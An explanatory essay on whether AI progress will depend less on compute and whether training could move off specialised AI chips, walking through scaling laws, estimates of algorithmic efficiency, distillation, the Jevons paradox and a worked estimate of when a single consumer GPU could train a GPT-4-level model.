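# Will compute matter less for AI progress, and could AI be trained on other hardware?

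## What it would mean for compute to matter less

Compute is the computing work that goes into developing or running an AI system and, by extension, the hardware that does this work. The companies that build the largest AI models have multiplied their use of it year after year since about 2010, and many forecasts of AI progress are essentially forecasts of compute. Two claims, if true, would weaken those forecasts and the regulations based on compute. The first is that compute will matter less to progress because better methods will get more out of the same amount. The second is that developers will train AI on hardware other than the specialised chips that fill today's AI data centres. Both suggest that a large stock of specialised chips is less decisive than it looks, but evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other, because the first is about how much computing AI needs and the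 second is about which machines can do it.

### How a training run uses compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, a measure of its speed. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

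A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In training, a computer feeds the model text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. For every token the computer first runs a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations. It then runs a backward pass to work out which way to shift each parameter, at about twice the cost of the forward pass, so four operations more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this count to estimate the compute of a whole run:

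C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts its training text at about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 parameters times 1.5 × 10^13 tokens gives roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 5% of the 3.8 × 10^25 reported in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At Meta's figure, a machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need some 1,200 years to train the model. Ten thousand such machines would need about 44 days if they lost no time waiting for one another. In practice they do lose time, because a processor that is waiting for data does no useful work, however fast it is on paper. This is why the interconnect, the links that carry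 data between processors, is important.

The formula ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their parameters on any given token, N must count only the active parameters, as in the calculations in *UberWeb* (2026). The formula also covers only pretraining, the initial pass over a large body of text. Full training compute includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scored well, but published estimates often cover only the final pretraining run. A model's training total also excludes inference compute, which is used to run the finished model, and experiment compute, which is used for research runs that do not themselves produce a released model.

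### Scaling laws, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, parameters or data. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For compute, a common form is

L = A × C^−α + L₀

The error equals a part that shrinks as compute grows plus a floor that no amount of compute removes. A sets the size of the shrinking part, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, though they expected the improvement to flatten out eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and interpreted it as the unpredictability of natural text, the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor.

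*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and a floor of 1.7, which gives a loss of about 1.90 for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, 1.84 for 10^25 and 1.80 for 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining error above the floor, so the absolute improvement shrinks each time. Diminishing returns have therefore been part of the scaling laws from the start. Anyone who claims that compute is starting to matter less must either mean something more than this or show that the gains have now become too small to be useful.

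The second of these is hard to infer from the loss. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, an objective measure such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. They point out that capabilities can appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. The formula is also a local fit rather than a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that different experimental settings give different slopes.

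The constants also change when methods improve. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better design and better data both raise algorithmic efficiency.

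Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If better methods have halved the operations a task takes since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

Developers do not always aim for the lowest loss per training FLOP, which complicates comparisons. Chinchilla's recipe uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheap to run. This uses extra training compute to save inference compute, and a bigger model could have reached a lower loss with the same training compute.

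### How fast frontier training compute is growing

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, publishes the standard figures. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly factor. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and their developers, but for this kind of trend Epoch AI selects the models trained with the most compute.

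The estimate has been stable. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, already put growth at 4 to 5 times a year. As a rough check, if compute had grown 4 times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have reached 1 × 10^25 by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. At 5 times a year, it would have reached 3 × 10^25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, which is between the two. The largest training run in Epoch's later summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, or about thirteen times the compute used for Llama 3. All of these figures count physical operations and are not adjusted for better methods.

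IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* reports an earlier breakdown that attributes about 40% of the growth to using more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips. Only the last follows from progress in hardware alone. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. The compute used in a single training run can keep growing faster than this supply only if the run uses an ever larger share of the chips or lasts ever longer.

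### Four things that "compute matters less" can mean

The most familiar meaning is that a fixed ability needs less compute than it used to. In AXRP's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla gave the example of the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was retraining OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with modern methods at a far lower cost. A fall in cost can overstate the saving in compute, because cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation without reducing the number of operations. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

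A different claim is that an extra unit of compute brings less improvement at the frontier. Under the scaling law, each additional FLOP already helps less than the one before, so the interesting question is whether doubling compute or multiplying it by ten still brings a noticeable improvement.

"Compute will matter less" can also mean that growth in compute will account for a smaller share of progress. Progress over a given period comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods, and the split can change. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to increases in scale.

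Finally, it can mean that compute no longer limits research, so that a laboratory given ten times as much would make no faster progress. Karpathy, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked ideas. After GPT-3, he would have known exactly what to do with it, and then asked for more. This is one researcher's recollection, and he allowed that compute might not remain the constraint.

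An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that every doubling of effective compute adds 5 points on some test. The leading laboratory quadruples its physical compute each year, and methods everybody can use double in efficiency each year.

| Year | Leader's compute | Efficiency | Leader's effective compute | Leader's score | Compute needed to score 50 | Score of a rival fixed at 100 units |
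|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 400 | 2 | 800 | 65 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 | 80 | 25 | 60 |

Reaching a fixed score of 50 takes a quarter as much compute in year 2 as it did in year 0. But doubling the leader's compute still adds 5 points in any year, and compute still accounts for 10 of the 15 points the leader gains each year. Compute also limits research as much as before. Suppose each trial of a new method uses a tenth as much compute as that year's largest run, and the laboratory sets aside as much compute for trials as for that run. It can then test ten ideas a year. If its staff have forty, thirty are left waiting in both year 0 and year 2.

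The other meanings can also hold independently of one another. Suppose the leader cannot get more chips in year 2 and stays at 400 units. Its score still rises from 65 to 70, entirely because of better methods. Compute growth accounts for none of the year's progress, but doubling compute would still have added 5 points. Compute's share of progress fell because chips were scarce, and the laboratory would presumably pay more for them than before.

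The last column of the table corresponds to the main result of Pilz and colleagues. They distinguish an access effect, in which greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which it also improves the performance of whoever spends the most. In the table, the rival with 100 units passes the old frontier but falls 20 points behind the new one. Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the leader also pulls away at first from a developer with a fixed budget, but the gap in loss later shrinks because both are approaching the same minimum loss.

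Most of this disagreement comes from whether performance has a ceiling. The invented test has no ceiling, and Pilz and colleagues say the leader's advantage depends on that. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, which are no longer limited by imitating human text. That exception is now a large one, since the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in initial training still helps.

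### The separate claim about hardware

An AI chip is a processor designed and sold for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such chips as fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs but less so at others. The second claim is that training will move from these chips to consumer GPUs (the graphics cards in gaming computers), ordinary processors, or many separately owned machines connected over the public internet.

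The formula 6 × N × D does not depend on the kind of chip. If somebody trained Llama 3 in the same way on gaming cards, the run would still take about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It might cost more or take longer, so alternative hardware should be judged on cost and time. Likewise, the leader in the invented example could move all 1,600 of its units to gaming cards without changing a number in the table. AI chips would then matter less, but compute would matter as much as before.

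The compute needed for a given ability could also fall a thousandfold while every developer kept using AI chips, because those chips still cost the least per operation.

When training a model to a fixed level of ability takes little enough compute, slow or awkward hardware can do it. Falling compute requirements therefore help people without AI chips train models as capable as older ones, but they do not bring frontier models within reach of such hardware as long as the leading developers keep using more compute.

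### Who relies on the answer

Forecasters rely on compute because it is the input to AI that is easiest to count and extrapolate. Epoch AI calls it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which the primer *Transformative AI and Compute* discusses, estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Forecasters can compare that estimate with the trend in compute. They can also account for a steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability by counting it as growth in effective compute. Weaker returns at the frontier would be a serious problem, because forecasters could no longer infer ability from compute. To predict what would happen if the supply of chips or electricity stalled, they need to know how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. They also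 need to know whether research has to wait for compute, because if it does, methods might stall as well.

Regulators rely on compute in two ways. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, set thresholds in FLOP, so that models above a certain training compute face extra duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends such thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training and others can verify it afterwards, but treats them only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. As reaching a given ability takes less compute, a model with a dangerous ability can fall below a threshold that would once have caught it, even if compute at the frontier is as valuable as ever. Other rules restrict access to chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes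 how a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, which gives governments a narrow point at which to control supply. Chip restrictions would become less effective if training moved to hardware that anyone can buy in a shop. A FLOP threshold would still apply to such a training run, provided that somebody noticed it.

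## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from about 3x to about 60x a year. A fall of 3x a year means the same result takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. At that rate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, compared with under fourteen months at 60x a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

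Researchers have two ways to measure how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. They can fit a formula to many training runs, with a term for improvement over time, and read the rate from that term. Or they can choose a level of performance, note the training compute of the first model to reach it, and look for later models that reached it with less.

### Fitting a formula to many training runs

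Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss and E is its floor. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few parameters (N) and too few training tokens (D). Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more over time, so they replaced N with N × e^(α′t) and D with D × e^(β′t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate α′ + β′ even if physical compute stays the same.

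The paper's dataset covers more than 400 language models tested on three standard collections of text, about 231 of which have every figure the formula needs. In the paper's preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of about 2.7x a year, which later authors usually round to 3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, uses updated data and reports the same central estimate with a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

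The figure is a historical average for pretraining alone, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. It also can't be split into gains from better methods and gains from better training text. Progress was probably uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, cut the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. They also warn against applying the trend over long periods. It implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute from 2014 to 2023, but they found no reduction as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

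A more basic problem is that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimate. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes to data improvements that came from the methods, and so understates progress. But developers with better methods may instead use less data because they need less to beat their rivals, and then the formula overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and developers' hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

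Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the published figure of 3x a year is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent β, which sets how fast error falls with more data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. The rate of progress, expressed as the logarithm of the yearly factor, is the yearly improvement divided by β. If the fitted β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. Dividing the logarithm of 3 (1.10) by nine gives 0.12, or about 1.13x a year. The compute requirement would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

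A rate of 1.13x a year seems too slow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 2x to 5x a year, whereas 1.13x a year would have given less than a doubling over the whole period. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, derives it for data alone and allows that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His estimate with Snodin and Becker, listed in the Epoch AI essay, is again about 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x. His note is therefore stronger evidence of large uncertainty than of slow progress.

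Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round this problem by measuring the value of compute only among models that share a recipe. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's ability on this scale, F its training compute, k the value of extra compute and b the quality of its methods and data. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families each contain models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way. Within a family b is constant, so the slope gives k, which averaged 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to produce the same gain, and this is the central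 estimate of the yearly fall.

That estimate has a range of 1x to 50x, mainly because k was estimated from twelve models. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and using the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 20x. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gave 2.7x a year. They think this is too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods.

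The move from 3x to 6x is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. The later study covers recent models and scores them on tests of ability rather than on predicting text, so it includes some of the gains from training after pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, compares the original estimate with two others: a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and about 3x from a study of falling prices. Both are close to the original estimate, but the price study measured the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

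### Matching an older model with less compute

The second method needs fewer assumptions about how compute and performance are related. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied it to image recognition by re-implementing 15 published models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts their finding that by 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. This means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. The article also points out that the result depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. An old method can reach an easy level with a bit more compute than a new one, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, so the new method seems to save far more when the level is hard.

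The highest current estimate also comes from matching. It appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The post measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once some model has it. For thirteen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author looked for models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through each series. The compute needed falls by 16x a year on the median line. It falls by 57x a year, which the title rounds up, on an average that weights the levels by how reliable the author judged them to be.

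The lines for individual levels differ widely, from 2x a year for one level to about 30,000x for the level of 45 points, according to the full post. In this dataset, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute. The whole field's methods did not improve that much in a week. The line for that level also covers less than seven months, and the calculation extrapolates it to a full year. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57x to about 25x.

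One critic argued in the comments that the result depended on inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and still 16x for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of working before they answer, use extra inference compute to reach scores that once took more training compute. The post counts only training compute, so a shift from training to inference looks like a reduction in the compute needed.

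Even so, their forecasts were similar. For the year to September 2026, the author forecast a 20x fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, and the critic forecast about 13x. The author's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The Rosetta Stone paper's matching method gave 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x, but the paper puts this result in an appendix because of strong doubts about the method's reliability. Epoch AI's essay estimates 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. For recent models, a rate between 5x and 20x a year is therefore much easier to defend than 60x, and 3x is probably too low if post-training is included.

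### What followers borrow from leaders

A developer that is catching up can use an existing model to help train its own. In distillation, it trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It can also have the larger model write or filter training text. Either way, the usual accounting includes only the compute used to train the student.

DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train. That counts as a saving of more than 30x, but making DistilBERT required training BERT first. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a year later a follower matches it with 10^24, a measured saving of 100x. If the follower would have needed 10^25 FLOP without the leader's model, better methods cut the compute by 10x and using the leader's model cut it by another 10x.

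Nobody knows how large the borrowed part is in practice. The main analysis in the Rosetta Stone paper excludes models that its authors believe were distilled. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x a year. But developers often do not disclose distillation, so both versions of the dataset probably contain some distilled models. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

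The MIRI post argues that there is no good reason to exclude distilled models, since followers will use existing models whenever they can. That is right for estimating how soon others can match a leader. But the compute savings from distillation are a poor measure of the leader's own gains, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The savings also depend on the leader continuing to train large models and letting others use them, which it may not do. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

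### One graphics card against GPT-4

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a future in which a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls based on compute would then probably stop working. How soon one consumer GPU could train even a model as capable as GPT-4 depends almost entirely on which of the rates above is right.

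Suppose a card performs 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year of continuous training, or about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 8,000 times as much. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by a factor of r each year, a year of training on the card will be enough after ln 8,000 / ln r years. The dates in the table are calculated from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and show when the year-long run could begin.

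| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a gap of 8,000x | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.2 | spring 2031 |
| 6x | 5.0 | spring 2028 |
| 8.6x | 4.2 | spring 2027 |
| 16x | 3.2 | mid-2026 |
| 60x | 2.2 | spring 2025 |

The 8.6x row uses the rate the MIRI post found for the 20-point level, which GPT-4 was the first model in its data to pass. On that trend, the compute needed to reach this level had fallen by about 150x by July 2025, but one card still fell short of it by about 50x. At 60x a year, one card would have been enough a few months earlier. That headline rate is an average over many levels, and it is too high for this one.

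The card might not have enough memory for training, even if it were fast enough. During training, a GPU has to store the parameters and several working values for each one, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A card with 32 gigabytes could therefore hold about 2 billion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, its 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP would be enough to train a model of that size on about 200 billion tokens. So the calculation assumes that future methods can fit GPT-4's ability into such a model, or that the card can keep part of a larger model in slower memory without losing much time.

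Judging by benchmark scores alone, this is more plausible than it sounds. EXAONE 4.0, one of the models that set the trend in the MIRI data, has 1.2 billion parameters and scores above GPT-4 on the index. The critic in the comments had no explanation for this result. It may be due to the index as much as to the model, since few people would expect a model that small to know as much as GPT-4.

The calculation also assumes that the first training run works, with no experiments beforehand, and it ignores the compute behind any borrowed training data. It keeps the card's speed fixed, but if cards doubled in speed every two years, the wait at 3x a year would shorten from 8.2 to 6.2 years. The most doubtful assumption is that a saving measured on large runs carries over to a run this small. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much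 larger ones, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains differ greatly with the amount of compute.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same GPU about 200,000 years. While the GPU's gap to matching GPT-4 shrank from 8,000x to about 50x, its gap to the largest training run grew 25-fold.

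### Whether falling needs make compute matter less

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Many commentators then predicted that AI companies would need fewer high-end chips. According to an Epoch AI essay from the following weeks, V3 used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models and performed as well as Llama 3 405B or better.

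V3 fits the long trend somewhat less neatly than the essay suggests. At 3x a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, but V3 came out about five months after Llama 3 405B. Llama was probably inefficient to begin with, as the critic of the MIRI post also believed, so comparing it with V3 makes progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI's later essay suggests that distillation may also have helped R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

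Demand for chips depends more on whether a new method has the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe or only the access effect. Distillation mostly has an access effect. DeepSeek's main changes to V3 were a more compact way for the model to store information from text it has processed and better ways of dividing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI expects these changes to work at the largest scales too. A leading laboratory that adopts them gets a better model from the same amount of compute, so it has more reason to do a large training run.

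Training costs since GPT-3 show both effects. Pilz and colleagues report that the cloud compute to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. OpenAI spent more rather than less, reportedly up to $100 million on training GPT-4.

For some tasks, falling compute needs do make compute matter less. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute has nothing left to gain. Pilz and colleagues point out that a ceiling on performance can be practical as well as technical, as when a voice control has to recognise only a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from a better grasp of rare words. The rate at which compute needs fall does not show whether AI as a whole is near such a ceiling.

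Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and others responded to the DeepSeek commentary by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. If the compute per task halves and people buy three times as many tasks, they use 1.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI's essay agrees with the conclusion but doesn't accept the analogy as proof. In today's energy markets, most studies find that efficiency lowers total use. Better fuel economy in cars mostly saves fuel, while more efficient water use has often led people to use more water. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from other things to AI when AI gets cheaper. As the price falls, AI's share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

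Past computing has been on both sides of that line. The essay cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the price of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and has since declined as a share, perhaps because people who already have a phone and a computer get little from buying another. The essay predicts that AI will avoid this decline because it could do work that people now do, and wages make up about 60% of GDP. But this assumes AI will become that capable, and someone who expects it to stall at the level of a good chatbot can accept the economic argument and still predict falling demand.

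The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency was improving quickly. This refutes the claim that efficiency gains must reduce spending, but it does not show that they caused the increase, since investors might have spent even more if methods had not improved.

Later developments also favour the essay. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years, or 1.4x a year. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5x a year, so spending on them is growing roughly 1.8x a year if that older trend still holds.

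The evidence is less clear for single training runs. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, according to the Rosetta Stone paper, performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's later essay says that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, mainly because of better data. So a leading developer can release a better model without a larger training run, at least for a while, even as the industry buys more chips.

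## Testing whether efficiency gains depend on having more compute

Some methods that save very little compute in a small training run can cut the compute for a large run by a factor of hundreds. But a single yearly rate of efficiency gains, whether 3x or 20x, is based on the assumption that a better method saves the same factor in every run. Part of what looks like progress in methods is therefore a result of larger runs, and gains from better methods would slow down if compute stopped growing.

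Researchers usually measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which researchers at MIT published in November 2025 and have since revised, treats this gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that level.

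Suppose the old method's loss above the floor is a × C^−α and the new method's is b × C^−β. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a / b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the new method's curve is steeper and crosses the old one at some amount of compute, beyond which the gain keeps growing. For example, with exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, a thousandfold increase in C multiplies the gain by ten. Below the crossing, the new method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only in small runs would probably drop it.

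### What small experiments can explain

The MIT team wanted to know which methods had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that, by its count, Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. It started with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component to measure its contribution. The team trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

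Most components saved little compute. The biggest savings came from rescaling the model's internal values before each attention step instead of after it (1.87x) and from a newer rule for adjusting the parameters (1.7x to 1.9x). A newer way of marking each token's position saved 1.44x, a newer activation function 1.17x, and newer schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments less than 1.05x.

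Together, these changes also save less than the product of their individual savings. For four of them, that product is 3.55x, but a "retro" Transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33x as much compute as the modern one. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Testing components one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The papers that first proposed these methods also tended to report larger gains than the team or later papers found.

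All the changes the team tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together saved 7.9x at this scale. The team then added estimates from other studies: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better training text and 1.6x for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

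### LSTMs against Transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading design for language models before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can process all of a passage's tokens at once. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Using a floor of 1.9, the team found that the loss above the floor fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer. The table is calculated from the two fitted curves.

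| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^13 | 1x |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6x |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37x |
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^25 | 3,600x |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so only the 10^15 row compares the two designs at amounts of compute the team actually tested.

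The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one. The steeper slope therefore came from the Transformer itself, and the components added since then reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the move from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, their rule gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. The Chinchilla fit gives about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

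The MIT team calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes by assuming that the Chinchilla formula for the loss is correct, and did no experiments on this. The two rules are nearly equivalent at 10^20 FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule saves 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and, by the same formula, about 46x at 10^25. This gain comes from correcting a mistake that wasted more compute as runs got larger, and developers can only correct it once.

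The paper uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as its training budget for 2023. At that scale, it attributes a 352x gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x to the new division of compute, and 2.6x to the changes that save the same factor at every scale. The product is about 3,360x, close to the last row of the table, although the abstract gives 6,930x. Because these gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. On that basis, the switch to Transformers and the new division of compute, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

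This is still 6.5x short of 22,000x. The team suggests that better data, better tokenisation, many small untested methods or an error in the fitted slopes could account for the difference. The total also depends heavily on compute scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may be only 20x, less than the 32x Moore's law would give over ten years. At the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4, the fitted curves would give about 60,000x.

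### Why the reference model matters

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. By the MIT team's calculation, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because their advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But each model is the same 2x more efficient than an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

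Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows whether the developer's methods are getting better. So a steady exponential trend relative to an old model is not evidence that anyone is improving on today's methods.

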